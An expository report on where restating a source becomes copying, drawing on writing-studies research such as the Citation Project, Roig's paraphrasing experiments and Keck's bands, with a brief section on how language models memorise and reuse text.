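# Where acceptable synthesis ends and copying begins, for human writers and language models

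## What counts as copying, patchwriting, paraphrase and synthesis

Much writing restates other writing. A student's term paper reports what historians have argued, and an encyclopedia entry condenses books. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, restate on a far larger scale, since they learn from a huge body of text and produce new text from it. Restating a source is ordinary and useful, but it becomes a problem when the new text follows the source too closely or hides its reliance on it. People have long disagreed about where that point lies.

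Suppose a paragraph in a report on town planning has content that also appears in an older article. The argument is in the same order, a few phrases match, and the paragraph ends by citing the article. Is it a fair synthesis or a copy? Most plagiarism rules require a yes-or-no decision about whether it is plagiarism. Researchers in writing studies, the field concerned with how people write and learn to write, would first ask how the paragraph uses the article, and they have names for several degrees of closeness. It is an open question whether those degrees give a clearer standard than the yes-or-no rules for what a language model may write.

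### The graded categories

The writing scholar Rebecca Moore Howard coined "patchwriting", the best known of these names, after reading papers from a class she taught in 1986. *A Plagiarism Pentimento* (Howard, 1992) defined it as "copying from a source text and then deleting some words", altering the grammar, or "plugging in one-for-one synonym substitutes". (The journal dates the article 1992, but later authors usually cite it as 1993.) Howard saw patchwriting as a way for beginners to learn unfamiliar academic language rather than a form of cheating.

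Her definition worked less well as a measuring tool. Howard and Sandra Jamieson later ran the Citation Project, a study of how US college students use sources, in which writing teachers sorted the citations in student papers into categories. The teachers struggled to apply the patchwriting category. In *The Evolution of the Citation Project*, Jamieson (2018) traces much of the difficulty to the definition's verbs. "Copying", "deleting" and "plugging in" suggest a writer with something to hide, so the coders began to judge the student. Once they had found one patchwritten sentence, they tended to see others, and marked quite clear paraphrases as patchwriting. They made the opposite mistake with well-written papers. The project therefore removed the writer from the definition and asked only whether a restatement was "staying close to the language of the source". A reader can apply that test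 without knowing what the writer intended or whether the writer was a person.

Jamieson (2013), in *Reading and Engaging Sources*, gives the five working definitions behind the project's main study, which covered sixteen colleges:

- Marked copying: the student repeats the source exactly, cites it, and shows clearly that the words are a quotation.
- Unmarked copying: the student repeats the source exactly and cites it, but gives no sign that the words are a quotation.
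- Patchwriting: the student partly restates anything from a single phrase to several sentences, but keeps "close to the language or syntax of the source".
- Paraphrase: the student restates a passage in "fresh language", sometimes keeping keywords.
- Summary: the student restates at least three consecutive sentences in fresh language and compresses their main points by at least half.

All five categories apply only to cited material. The project's coders ignored the rest, so the scheme doesn't cover a student who copied a page without naming the source. Giving credit (telling the reader whose words or ideas a text uses) is separate from how closely the text follows its source's wording.

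"Fresh" is the vague term in these definitions, and the project later tried to quantify it. *Plagiarism, Patchwriting, and Undergraduate Students* (Wittstock, 2017) quotes a version from the project's website that limits a paraphrase to 20% of the source's language. The 20% excludes articles, prepositions, proper names, technical terms, other keywords and accurate synonyms, but includes words whose form the student has changed, such as a verb in a new tense. Santa Clara University's student glossary, *Citation Terminology*, gives the same 20% limit for summaries.

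Teachers often use the word "synthesis", but the project had no code for it, so this report uses its own definition. Synthesis combines several sources into a point or account that none of them gives alone. The other categories measure how closely a passage follows one source, while synthesis describes what the writer has made from several, so a writer can build a synthesis out of patchwritten sentences.

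### One passage in seven versions

An example makes the differences easier to see. The following passage of 41 words is invented, and so is its author, whom we can call Marsh:

> Small towns often lose their bakeries first. Supermarkets sell cheap bread at a loss to draw in shoppers, and independent bakers cannot match those prices for long. Once the bakery closes, neighbouring shops lose the morning trade that kept them open.

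The first five versions below restate only the passage's 20-word middle sentence. The summary and the synthesis draw on the whole passage, and the synthesis also uses a second invented author, Pell, who reports that towns with a daily market kept their other shops after the bakery closed. Every version is assumed to credit Marsh. The counts include only identical words. A hyphenated word counts as one, and a repeated word counts no more often than it occurs in the part of Marsh's passage that the version restates.

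| Version | Text | Words | Words shared with Marsh | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked copying | "Supermarkets sell cheap bread at a loss to draw in shoppers, and independent bakers cannot match those prices for long." | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unmarked copying | The same sentence without quotation marks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Patchwriting | To attract customers, supermarkets sell low-cost bread at a loss, and local bakers cannot equal such prices for long. | 19 | 13 | 4 |
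| Patchwriting by synonym | Grocery chains offer inexpensive loaves below cost to attract customers, but small producers are unable to equal such rates indefinitely. | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | A supermarket can afford to lose money on bread that brings customers in; a family baker who charged as little would soon go under. | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Summary | By driving out the baker, cut-price supermarket loaves can also cost nearby businesses their early customers. | 16 | 2 | 1 |
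| Synthesis | A street may need a reason for daily visits more than it needs bread: Marsh's towns lost shops after the bakery went, while Pell's, which had a market, did not. | 30 | 7 | 2 |

Shared words are only a rough guide to the category. The marked and unmarked copies share the same number of words with Marsh, but only the one in quotation marks is accepted practice. The synonym version shares fewer words with Marsh than the paraphrase does, yet it is worse because it follows the original clause by clause and swaps each expression for a near equivalent. The paraphrase starts again from the idea and rebuilds it as a contrast between two kinds of seller. In *Patchwriting*, Nelms (2015) uses an example from the psychologist Miguel Roig to make the same point, that a writer can replace most of the vocabulary and still be patchwriting if the passage keeps its structure.

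The 20% limit does not settle these cases either. It exempts accurate synonyms, so the synonym version passes as a paraphrase even though its syntax makes it patchwriting. The result for the ordinary patchwritten version depends on which words the reader exempts. It shares 13 words with Marsh's sentence, six of which are exempt as an article, prepositions or obvious keywords ("supermarkets", "bread", "bakers"). The other seven make up 35% of Marsh's sentence, which is over the limit. A more lenient reader might also exempt "loss" and "prices" as keywords and "to" as a preposition, leaving four words, or exactly 20%, which is allowed.

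Real student prose is much the same. Jamieson (2013) quotes a patchwritten sentence about cannabis research that reproduces 27 of the 41 words in its source sentence, and three more in changed form, all in the original order. It contains only three copied runs of four or more words. Elsewhere in the student's paper, using the same web page, the student merged two sentences into one, kept a few terms that would be hard to replace, and explained that the figures showed a jump in scientific interest. Jamieson counts that as a successful paraphrase.

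### Binary rules and the interests behind them

A binary rule classes every text as either plagiarised or not. The hard cases in the table for such a rule are the copy that is cited but not marked as a quotation and the two patchwritten versions. Many colleges treat all three as plagiarism. Jamieson, following the professional body for directors of US college writing programmes, calls them misuse of sources, meaning that the writer quotes, paraphrases or cites badly but does not hide the source.

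Jamieson and Howard (2019), in *Rethinking the relationship between plagiarism and academic integrity*, go further, arguing that patchwriting does not fit a division into honest and dishonest writing. They want teachers to treat it as bad writing, on a par with poor grammar or punctuation, and to reserve charges of cheating for unambiguous acts such as buying a paper. By contrast, the linguist Diane Pecorari, whom Nelms quotes, defines patchwriting as "a type of plagiarism" that lacks deceptive intent. The two sides largely agree on what a patchwritten sentence looks like but disagree about what to call it, which is partly a disagreement about the purpose of rules against plagiarism.

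Rules on copying protect at least four interests, and these do not always point the same way.

One concern is the author's credit. Marsh noticed something about bakeries and should be named for it, whatever words a later writer uses. A good paraphrase that doesn't name Marsh wrongs Marsh more than a patchwritten sentence that does.

Schools and universities also have an interest in evidence that a student has learned. Teachers tend to take apparent summaries and paraphrases as proof that the student understood the reading, which Jamieson thinks is often a mistake. Swapping in synonyms can reveal that the student didn't understand it. Gardiner, who teaches English at the University of Alabama, imagines a student restating a passage by the psychologist Dan Ariely and changing his description of signing a form as a "moral prophylactic" to an "ethical condom". The student names Ariely, so he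 more or less gets his credit, but the paraphrase is no longer evidence of learning. This interest mostly disappears outside education, because newspaper readers aren't assessing the reporter's ability to paraphrase.

Copyright protects the owner's market. A person who prints and sells a whole novel without permission harms its publisher even if the novelist's name is on every page. Jamieson and Howard describe the nineteenth-century argument over copyright as economic and the twentieth-century argument over borrowed text as ethical. The two are easy to confuse, and *Originality, Imitation, and Plagiarism*, edited by Eisner and Vicinus, includes a chapter by Laura Murray on the harm caused by confusing plagiarism with copyright infringement.

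Finally, readers need to trace a claim to its source to check it. Pecorari once sorted student passages by this standard alone. As Jamieson recounts in her history of the Citation Project, Pecorari called a passage transparent if a reader could tell where the source was in use, ideally where it began and ended, and opaque if the source blurred into the student's own prose. A synthesis can be original as a whole and still fail this standard badly if the reader can't tell which half of a sentence came from Marsh and which from Pell.

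So the reader of the town-planning paragraph may have several correct answers. If the paragraph is patchwritten and cited, the older article's author gets credit and other readers can trace the claim, but a teacher who assigned it as an exercise has reason to be unhappy.

### How a model comes by text

One source of a language model's answers is its training text, a vast collection of documents. During training, its developers use this text to adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The finished model does not store this text as files, but it may still be able to reproduce particular passages, which researchers call memorisation. Training leaves the model no record of which documents contributed to a given sentence, which makes it difficult to credit sources.

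A model can also write from a supplied source, such as a document that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches, much as a student writes with the book open. It can then name the source it is using. An answer can also draw on both training and a supplied source. For example, an answer about Marsh's article might restate the supplied passage and add a detail about supermarkets from training.

Researchers who compare a model's output with possible sources call it verbatim reuse when the output repeats a source word for word, and near-verbatim reuse when it makes only small changes. Non-literal copying means following a source's events, characters, argument or method in different words. Researchers usually measure the first two with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word pieces. Marsh's middle sentence contains seventeen 4-grams and sixteen 5-grams. The first patchwritten version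 repeats one of the 4-grams and none of the 5-grams, so the choice of n determines whether the measurement detects any reuse. If a model retold Marsh's whole chain of causes, from cheap bread to shuttered shops, in wording as new as the paraphrase's, it would repeat hardly any n-grams, and somebody would have to compare the arguments to detect the copying.

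## How students use their sources: studies that code finished papers

Researchers developed the graded categories of source use by closely comparing finished student papers with the sources they cite. They decide, passage by passage, whether the student quoted, copied, patchwrote, paraphrased or summarised. Their counts are the best evidence of how people use sources when they write for a grade rather than in an experiment. The coding also tests the categories, because a category that trained readers cannot apply consistently would be a poor standard for anyone.

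### From one class to a pilot study

The earliest count comes from Howard's 1986 class at Colgate University, in New York State. Jamieson recounts that nine of the 26 first-year students patchwrote when they had to restate complex material. Because one teacher had judged one class, nobody could tell whether that share, about a third, was typical.

In 2006, doctoral students in Howard's seminar at Syracuse University tried to be more systematic, applying Pecorari's labels, transparent and opaque, to papers from their own university. According to Jamieson's history of the project, they dropped the labels by the third paper, because without definitions they could not agree on what to call transparent. They also concluded that nobody can judge how a student has used a source without reading the source.

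Two of those students, Tricia Serviss and Tanya Rodrigue, later ran a pilot study with Howard, published in 2010 as *Writing from Sources, Writing from Sentences*. They collected 18 papers that students had handed in for a grade at one private university and noted which kinds of source use each contained. Sixteen contained patchwriting, and none contained a summary, though the researchers would have counted even a single paragraph condensed to half its length as one.

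The students had worked from individual sentences, which Howard and her colleagues saw as a danger. Condensing a chapter requires a writer to choose what matters and find a new order for it, but a writer who restates one sentence has little to work with except its words. That makes it easy to stay too close to them, and possible to finish without understanding the source.

### How the Citation Project coded its papers

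Howard and Jamieson wanted numbers that would persuade people outside writing studies, so they needed data from more than one university. For the Citation Project, they gathered papers from first-year writing courses at 16 US institutions, ranging from community colleges to Ivy League universities. Thirteen of the 16 sent their papers in the 2009-10 academic year. Coders read only pages 2 to 6 of each paper so that long papers would not dominate the results. They read 50 pages from each institution, usually from ten papers, with a few more where students had written less. The team read 800 pages by 174 students, retrieved the 930 sources cited on those pages, and coded 1,911 citations.

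Before the coding began, a researcher drew a box around each passage that a student had credited to a source, and the coders judged only those passages. The project set this limit because two coders in an earlier round had each spent several hours searching the web, without success, for the origin of passages that looked to them like plagiarism. For most papers, two people coded separately and then agreed on one result. When a pair could not agree, one of the project's leaders recoded the paper.

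The coders used the 20% limit on shared language to separate patchwriting from paraphrase. Jamieson and Howard, who designed the graded scheme, called the limit "inescapably arbitrary" in a 2011 interview with Project Information Literacy, a group that studies how students find and use information. They urged people to use it only for research, which rules out using it to decide whether a student has done wrong. The coders needed a number in order to agree with one another, but Jamieson and Howard thought that whether a restatement is acceptable depends on the task, the writer, the reader and the occasion.

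The line worked fairly well within the research. Jamieson reports high agreement between coders after training, and the team got very similar results when it recoded a random sample by counting copied strings of words, a method the psychologist Miguel Roig had used in experiments. But Jamieson admits that some coders became "wildly inaccurate" when they knew a paper came from their own institution, because they tended to excuse patchwriting as paraphrase. The project then barred coders from knowingly marking such papers. It seems that writing teachers can apply the graded categories consistently if they have the source, a second reader and no loyalty to the writer, but few teachers marking essays have all three.

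### What the students did

The table's citation columns count every use of a source, and its paper columns count the students who used a source in a given way at least once in the five pages the coders read.

| Kind of source use | Citations | Share of 1,911 citations | Papers containing it | Share of 174 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked quotation | 793 | 41.5% | 159 | 91.4% |
| Paraphrase | 609 | 31.9% | 135 | 77.6% |
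| Patchwriting | 306 | 16.0% | 91 | 52.3% |
| Summary | 120 | 6.3% | 71 | 40.8% |
| Unmarked copying, with a citation | 83 | 4.3% | 33 | 19.0% |

Just over half of the students patchwrote, so patchwriting was normal behaviour among them, even though it made up only a small share of citations. It also accounted for a third of the 915 occasions on which a student either paraphrased or patchwrote. The coders would probably have found more students patchwriting if they had read whole papers. That may partly explain why the pilot, in which coders did so, found patchwriting in 89% of papers, although the pilot also used an earlier definition and took all its papers from one university.

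Most of the 16 institutions classed both patchwriting and unmarked copying as plagiarism, or at least as a breach of their integrity rules, and some could dismiss a student for it. Under a strict reading of those rules, one citation in five would have been a violation, and more than half of the students would have committed one. A binary rule gives a teacher little help in identifying students who intended to cheat if half of a first-year class breaks it.

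The students who patchwrote were also, almost without exception, students who could paraphrase. Of the 91 papers with patchwriting, 88 contained at least one successful paraphrase as well, often of the same source. The student who wrote about cannabis research is one of them. Her paper cites a web page by NORML, a group that campaigns to reform US marijuana laws, and two of her passages from that page show the difference:

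| | Patchwritten passage | Paraphrased passage |
|---|---|---|
| What she kept | 27 of the source's 41 words | Mostly single words and pairs, such as "journal article" |
| What she changed | "Growing body" became "increasing amount", and "cannabis" became "cannabinoids" | Two sentences became one, in her own language |
| What she added | Nothing | A reading of the figures for 1996 to 2008 as "evidence of a jump in interest" |

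If altered forms and near equivalents count, 36 of the 41 words have a counterpart in the patchwritten version. In the paraphrase, the student's wording moved away from the source because she had understood the figures and stated what they meant. Jamieson thinks a student who switches between paraphrase and patchwriting like this, and cites both passages the same way, probably doesn't know that one of them is faulty. That is plausible, but a student who knew the rule and was in a hurry would produce the same pattern.

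### Writing from sentences

Jamieson and Howard describe these students as writing from sentences rather than from sources. They calculate that about 94% of the citations draw on only one or two sentences of the source. That figure counts every citation that was not a summary, so it may be a little too high. A student could quote a long paragraph, or restate four sentences without shortening them by half, and still be counted.

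Jamieson also found that 46.3% of all citations were to the first page of a source and 23.2% to the second, while only 9.4% were to the eighth page or beyond. Students cited more than half of the sources only once in the five pages. Jamieson concludes that nobody can be sure the students understood their sources, or even read them. The concentration on early pages is partly explained by the length of the sources. In the interview with Project Information Literacy, Jamieson and Howard mention that 44% of the citations were to sources of four pages or fewer.

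The shortage of summaries is harder to explain, because some of the students had taken courses that required summary papers, literature reviews or annotated bibliographies before the final paper. They had practised summarising but mostly didn't do it in the final paper. Many of the students were able to summarise, since 71 of the 174 did so at least once.

A page that cites six authors may look like synthesis even if the student worked from single sentences. Dahlen (2025), in *At the Intersection of Information Literacy and Written Communication*, describes a smaller study that looked for synthesis itself. Six faculty members at California State University, Monterey Bay, spent two full days coding 14 papers, with 204 citations in total, from third-year writing courses in 2022-23. They counted any connection a student made between information from more than one source as synthesis, which is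 a much lower bar than making a point that isn't in any single source. Even so, they saw no sign of synthesis in 88% of cases.

The same pattern appears elsewhere. Yoo, in *Reading‒Writing Connections*, reviews 92 studies of people writing syntheses in English as a second language. In one of them, Doolan (2021) gave students a task that explicitly required synthesis. Both native and second-language writers rarely integrated their sources, and Doolan counted only 2% of the source use as true synthesis. If acceptable synthesis means a new account built from several sources, most students seldom produce it, even when the task requires it.

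Dahlen's team also found that in 21% of the cases, the student cited a source for information that the source had taken from somewhere else. In 71% of those indirect citations, the student did not name the person whose idea it was. Counting citations would not reveal this failure of credit, because each of these claims had a citation.

### Is patchwriting a stage in learning?

Howard defended patchwriting as part of learning. In her 1992 article she called it "a healthy effort to gain membership in a new culture", meaning that students borrow academic phrases because they are trying to become people who write that way. Pecorari (2022), in *Plagiarism and English for academic purposes*, recalls a similar 1989 study in which Hull and Rose watched a nursing student rely on the language of her sources while varying some of the words. They thought her teachers should set aside their worries about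 error for a time and encourage her to imitate.

People often confuse the claim that patchwriting fades as writers gain experience with the claim that patchwriting helps them become better writers. The first could be true without the second, because students might outgrow patchwriting without having learned much from it.

There is decent evidence that experience affects how students use sources. Pecorari cites Gilmore and colleagues, who used text-matching software on postgraduates' writing in 2010 and found less plagiarism among students who had spent longer in postgraduate study and among those who referred more to primary research. Keck reported in 2014 that first-year undergraduates relied more on their sources' words than advanced undergraduates did. Whether English was the student's first language made little difference. Supporters of Howard's view also point to longitudinal studies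 of postgraduates in several countries, in which writers made fewer citation errors as they settled into their disciplines.

Gilmore's team and Keck compared newer students with more experienced ones instead of following the same students over time, so their results could be skewed if those who struggle with sources are more likely to leave. Gilmore's team also did not state how much matching text a paper had to contain to count as plagiarised, which makes the study hard to repeat.

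Other findings fit poorly with the idea that patchwriting is a stage writers grow out of. Dahlen's students had been at college for a couple of years, yet 37% of their paraphrases were patchwritten, close to the third found in the Citation Project's first-year papers. They did summarise more, in 21% of citations against 6%. Dahlen warns that 14 papers from one university cannot represent students in general, but these papers show no decline in patchwriting.

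Pecorari's own research on postgraduates is the hardest case for the claim. *Original Reproductions*, her 2002 doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, concerns 17 students in science, engineering, social science and the humanities, none of whom had English as a first language. She compared their writing with the sources and interviewed both the students and their supervisors. According to Jamieson, she found that 16 of the 17 had written at least one passage in which half or more of the words came from a source without being marked as quotation. These students were far beyond their first year, and they borrowed wording more widely than Howard's first-year students had.

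Pecorari offers an explanation that helps reconcile these results. In a later study of postgraduates, she separated the habits that readers can see in a finished text from those they can't. Students had largely picked up the visible habits of their fields, such as preferring research articles to books. They were much more likely to go wrong on invisible ones, such as using their own words when they don't quote. A student can read a hundred articles without finding out how closely the writers followed their sources, so someone has to teach students these invisible habits.

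People writing for publication also reuse wording. Flowerdew and Li (2007) studied Chinese science postgraduates who were writing journal articles. Some kept notebooks of stock phrases such as "Here we report", which few academics would object to. Others took what they found useful from published articles they kept to hand, so their own papers contained long and quite specific strings of other people's words. Flowerdew and Li refused to call this plagiarism, arguing that the sciences should not have to follow the standards of the humanities. Established academics also reuse wording. In an experiment, Roig found that 22% of psychology professors patchwrote when they restated a difficult text from outside their field.

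So experience seems to reduce patchwriting without ending it, and patchwriting is probably not just a stage of learning. The difficulty of the source explains more. The cannabis student patchwrote only one of her two passages, though she was at the same stage of learning in both. The professors patchwrote when the text was hard and outside their field. Jamieson and Howard likewise told Project Information Literacy: "Patchwriting occurs whenever a writer struggles with a source text."

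There is much less evidence that patchwriting teaches the writer. Pecorari complained in 2022 that, more than 30 years after Hull and Rose, researchers still had not explored whether encouraging imitation helps. She proposed having volunteers read sources and write from them at least four times over an academic year, with permission to imitate freely, so that researchers could see how their writing changed. Most studies are not designed to answer that question. Of the 92 that Yoo reviewed, 39% observed a single sitting and 29% lasted ten weeks or longer. Some studies do track change, such as Soomin Jwa's on how second-language undergraduates develop their use of sources, published in the journal CCC in February 2026. But evidence that writers improved would not by itself show that copying caused the improvement.

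A teacher may forgive patchwriting because the student is struggling, and there is good evidence that students who patchwrite do struggle. A teacher could also forgive it because it helps the writer, but nobody has yet supplied evidence that it does, and this reason would apply only to writers who learn from the attempt.

### Where the measurements differ

In these studies, the share of writers who patchwrote ranges from a third of Howard's class to nearly all of Pecorari's postgraduates, but the figures are hard to compare because the researchers used different criteria. The Citation Project's coders looked for restatements that used more than 20% of the source's language. Pecorari looked for passages in which at least half of the words came from a source. Keck also set a threshold of half, but she counted only words in what she called unique links, meaning content words or phrases that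 a reader can trace to exactly one place in the source. She classed restatements that met this threshold as near copies.

A student who keeps 30% of a source's language is a patchwriter by the Citation Project's limit but falls far short of Pecorari's. Pecorari has asked researchers to agree on a common method for describing how a text relates to its sources, covering how much the writer copied, how far they altered it and whether they acknowledged it. She suggests testing the method by asking teachers whether the descriptions help them decide if a text uses its sources properly. Until researchers agree on such a method, the graded categories are clearer as descriptions than as measurements. Readers can largely agree on what makes one restatement closer to its source than another, but they have no shared threshold for what is too close.

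### What a finished paper leaves out

A coder sees only the finished text and has to guess at the writer's motive. Pecorari's interviews partly fill this gap, since her postgraduates explained how they had written particular passages. She concluded from their accounts and their texts that they had not meant to plagiarise. Using the texts as well strengthens her conclusion, because people have reasons to deny cheating. She has since acknowledged the general problem that a student who made a genuine mistake and one who only claims to have made one may give a teacher the same explanation.

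Dahlen's team also asked 100 students in seven classes about their choices. These were not the students whose papers the team had coded. The most common reason for paraphrasing, given by 41%, was that it was efficient. 37% said it was preferable to quoting, and 37% said it improved the style or impact of their writing. Many students, then, wanted to finish the paper rather than to deceive a teacher or join a new culture. A rule that sorts students into cheats and learners doesn't account for that motive.

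The Citation Project also did not count uncited copying, and Jamieson and Howard told Project Information Literacy that they did not know whether there was any. Its finding that 16% of citations were patchwritten therefore does not show how much students plagiarise.

The project also can't show how any writer changed, since each student supplied one extract from one paper. It can't show how students as a whole changed either. In 2011 Jamieson and Howard were looking for papers written before 1994 to find out whether students had patchwritten as much before the web made copying easy. They expected to find plenty of patchwriting in those papers.

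In California, Castellon, Hernandez and colleagues are repeating the Citation Project's work about 20 years after it began collecting papers, as described in *Citation Project Replication (2025-2026)*. The team, which includes Serviss from the original pilot, collected writing from 18 sections of required lower-division courses in autumn 2025 and chose 20 papers for a first round of coding. They planned to present initial findings in March 2026 at the main US conference of college writing teachers, in Cleveland. Their project page gives the design and research questions but no counts, so the 2009-10 figures remain the ones to use for first-year students.

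Unlike the first coders, those in the replication cannot assume that a clumsy restatement is the student's own work, or even a person's, because in a paper from autumn 2025 a chatbot may have restated the source before the student saw it. They can still place the sentence in one of the five categories, but they can no longer treat a good paraphrase as a sign that the student understood the reading.

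## How people paraphrase and judge paraphrase: experiments and surveys

The students in the Citation Project worked from different sources, so nobody can tell how much of their patchwriting was due to the writer and how much to a difficult text. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same passage to restate or judge.

### Restating a passage on request

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Miguel Roig asked 196 undergraduates to imagine that they were writing a paper and had found a useful two-sentence paragraph in a journal article (*When college students' attempts at paraphrasing become instances of potential plagiarism*, 1999). The students came from introductory courses in psychology, biology and computer science at two colleges. Their instruction, quoted by Jamieson, was to rewrite the paragraph as well as they could "in a manner that would not constitute plagiarism".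 Roig expected that nobody would deliberately misuse the source after this warning.

Even so, 46% of the students copied most or all of a sentence with at most trivial changes, such as one or two substituted words, and 68% kept at least one string of five or more consecutive words. Few people would deliberately cheat just after a researcher had told them not to, so these students either could not do better or thought they had done enough.

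Roig then gave another group of undergraduates a similar but easier paragraph from a textbook. Only 9% to 19% of their paraphrases contained that kind of copying. These were different students, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the difficulty of the text matters a great deal.

He also checked whether the paraphrases were accurate. About half distorted the original's meaning, with little difference between the easier text (50%) and the harder one (52%). So a student can avoid copying and still get the source wrong, and counting shared words alone won't detect that.

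Jamieson describes a small 1985 study by Kennedy that may show how good paraphrasers work. Its three fluent readers put their sources aside before writing, while the less fluent ones kept going back to the sources and copying pieces from them.

### What students think they are allowed to do

Some of the copying probably comes from misunderstanding the rules. Roig (1997), in *Can Undergraduate Students Determine Whether Text Has Been Plagiarized*, showed 316 students a paragraph and ten versions of it, eight of which he classed as plagiarised. One was a word-for-word copy with a citation but no quotation marks, and 57% of the students said it was not plagiarised. Another was a thorough paraphrase with no citation, and 54% said that was not plagiarised either.

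These versions combined two faults, missing credit and wording too close to the source, so Roig ran a second study to separate them. He told 231 new students to assume that every version cited its source correctly, and asked only whether the writer had changed the text enough. About 73% rejected a barely altered version, compared with roughly 40% in the first study, but 65% accepted a version that named the original author and made only superficial changes. Only ten students classified all six versions correctly. Roig concluded that students judge mainly by whether the writer acknowledges the author, and much less by how far the wording has changed.

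That view has some merit because it puts the author's credit first, which is one of the interests that rules on copying protect. One of the four experts who checked Roig's answers also wondered whether the version most students accepted was a correct paraphrase.

### Professors as judges and as writers

Roig later put the same kind of question to 138 professors at several institutions in New York. They read a two-sentence paragraph and six rewritten versions, and marked each version as plagiarised, not plagiarised or impossible to determine. Schwabl, Rossiter and Abbott (2013) report in *University Students’ and Instructors’ Paraphrasing and Citation Knowledge and Practices* that the professors disagreed with one another and that 44% accepted patchwriting.

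When Roig had professors write paraphrases, some copied too. Among psychologists, 26% took wording from a difficult paragraph, but only 3% from an easier one. Martin (2005), in *Plagiarism and Collaboration*, reports Roig's explanation that professors working with unfamiliar material may have stayed close to the original for fear of getting it wrong. On this account, patchwriting is a cautious and reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which words matter.

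A worked example in Roig's guide *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices* shows how hard it can be to paraphrase technical prose without copying it or changing its meaning. Roig tries to paraphrase two sentences from the journal *Science* about how an enzyme acts on a protein that packages DNA. Most of the terms have no substitute. For example, "affinity" has an exact meaning in biochemistry that thesaurus synonyms such as "attraction" and "friendship" don't convey. His paraphrase therefore looks a lot like the original, and he admits that a strict reader could call it plagiarism. It also changes the meaning. In the original, the enzyme starts the silencing by chemically modifying one amino acid, whereas in Roig's version the amino acid itself is silenced.

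The manuals that students and professors consult don't agree either. Discussing his studies of professors, Roig cites a writing handbook in which Troyka tells students to reword the source and "not merely change a few words". The 1994 manual of the American Psychological Association (APA), which most psychologists follow, described paraphrasing as "rearranging the order of a sentence and changing some of the words". Much patchwriting would count as paraphrase under the APA's definition but not under Troyka's. However, Roig notes that the APA manual's own example of a paraphrase followed the stricter approach.

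### Keck's measure of retained wording

The linguist Casey Keck wanted to describe paraphrases by degree instead of passing or failing them. She sorts them into four bands by the share of their words that belong to unique links, meaning wording traceable to one place in the source. The last column of the table gives the band for three of the restatements of Marsh's sentence about bakeries.

| Band | Share of the paraphrase's words in unique links | Marsh example |
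|---|---|---|
| Near Copy | 50% or more | The ordinary patchwritten version: 11 of 19 words (58%) |
| Minimal Revision | 20% to 49% | None |
| Moderate Revision | 1% to 19% | The good paraphrase: 1 of 24 words (4%) |
| Substantial Revision | None | Patchwriting by synonym: 0 of 20 words |

Keck (2006), in *The Use of Paraphrase in Summary Writing*, sorted paraphrases into bands ranging from Near Copy to Substantial Revision and compared 79 students writing in their first language with 74 writing in their second. Both groups used about five paraphrases per summary. The second-language writers produced significantly more Near Copies, and the first-language writers produced more Moderate and Substantial Revisions.

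Keck (2014) revisited that result, which could easily feed a stereotype about foreign students. *Copying, Paraphrasing, and Academic Writing Development* reports that a small number of second-language students who copied extensively accounted for their group's higher average. The two groups also restated many of the same excerpts, mostly ones that introduced the problem or gave the author's thesis.

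Skill in the language still affects how much writers copy. Setoodeh, in *The Effect of Proficiency and Task Type on the Use of Paraphrase*, applied Keck's bands to 127 Iranian students of English and found that the advanced students made fewer Near Copies than the intermediate ones. In the opinion pieces, which half of the students wrote, the weakest group copied an average of 1.81 sentences outright and wrote 0.45 expressing their own ideas, while the advanced group copied none and wrote 3.80.

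### Why retained wording is not a measure of quality

If a teacher used the bands as grades, the Marsh version that replaces each expression with a synonym would score above the good paraphrase, because it keeps none of Marsh's content words and so falls in the top band. Keck's measure accurately describes how much wording a writer has kept, but a teacher can't use it to judge whether the writer restructured the sentence or understood it.

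Zhang, Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Profiling L2 learners’ paraphrasing competence in English academic writing*, object to the common practice of judging second-language students by how much of a source they alter compared with native writers. They argue that both groups are too varied for this comparison and develop along different paths. Instead, they used a questionnaire in which 297 Chinese and Japanese students rated themselves on vocabulary, sentence structure, avoiding plagiarism, use of sources and the thinking behind a paraphrase. From the answers, they identified three profiles: students who struggled, students who were average but mentally active, and capable students who were especially strong on vocabulary. Their objection is more convincing than their questionnaire, because Roig's students were poor judges of paraphrase, and there's no obvious reason to trust students' ratings of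 their own paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing can also be scored separately for quantity and quality, as Ono (2021) did in *Japanese University Students’ Integrated Writing Skills in Listening-to-Write Tasks*. Seventy Japanese students each heard one of two short lectures and summarised it in English. An experienced teacher gave each summary one mark for how much the student had paraphrased and another for how well. Students who heard the lecture on business scored significantly higher on quality than those who heard the one on space travel, but the groups did not differ significantly on quantity. This suggests that the two scores measure different things, though the evidence is modest because there was only one marker and different students heard each lecture.

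Ono also describes a 2005 study by Cumming and colleagues in which the link between copying and English proficiency depended on the task. Test-takers with better English copied fewer phrases when they wrote from a text they had read, but more when they wrote from a lecture. The likely reason is that a listener has to catch a phrase before repeating it, so copying from a lecture was partly a sign of comprehension.

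### The same passages before several markers

Pecorari and Shaw (2010), in *University teachers discussing plagiarism*, tried to find out what teachers consider besides wording when they judge what is acceptable. They showed eight experienced teachers at Swedish universities, mostly biologists, five passages from two British master's dissertations in biology. Each passage appeared with its source, and the shared words were in red.

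| Passage | Length in words | Words also in the source | Names the source | Acceptable | Borderline or depends | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 12 (32%) | No | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 28 | 22 (79%) | Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Short | All except the citation | Yes | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 27 | 26 (96%) | No | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 311 | 283 (91%) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The fifth passage, by far the longest, was the only one on which all eight teachers agreed. The first two received the same split of verdicts, although one shared a third of its words with its source and the other more than three-quarters. A cut-off on the share of copied words would match the majority verdicts only if it fell between 79% and 91%, and it would still contradict three of the teachers on one passage each.

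The teachers differed in their reasons as well as their verdicts. One rejected the first passage because it named no source, while another could not decide without knowing whether experts would regard the facts as common knowledge. The only teacher to reject the second passage did so because the student had cited a text that was itself citing other work, not because of the wording. Another teacher defended the wording, saying that there are only so many ways to say the same thing and that a weaker writer who tried to change it might mislead the reader. Teachers often avoided the word "plagiarism" even when they disapproved. All eight rejected the fifth passage, but only three called it plagiarism, and one of those three then wondered whether the student had simply not understood.

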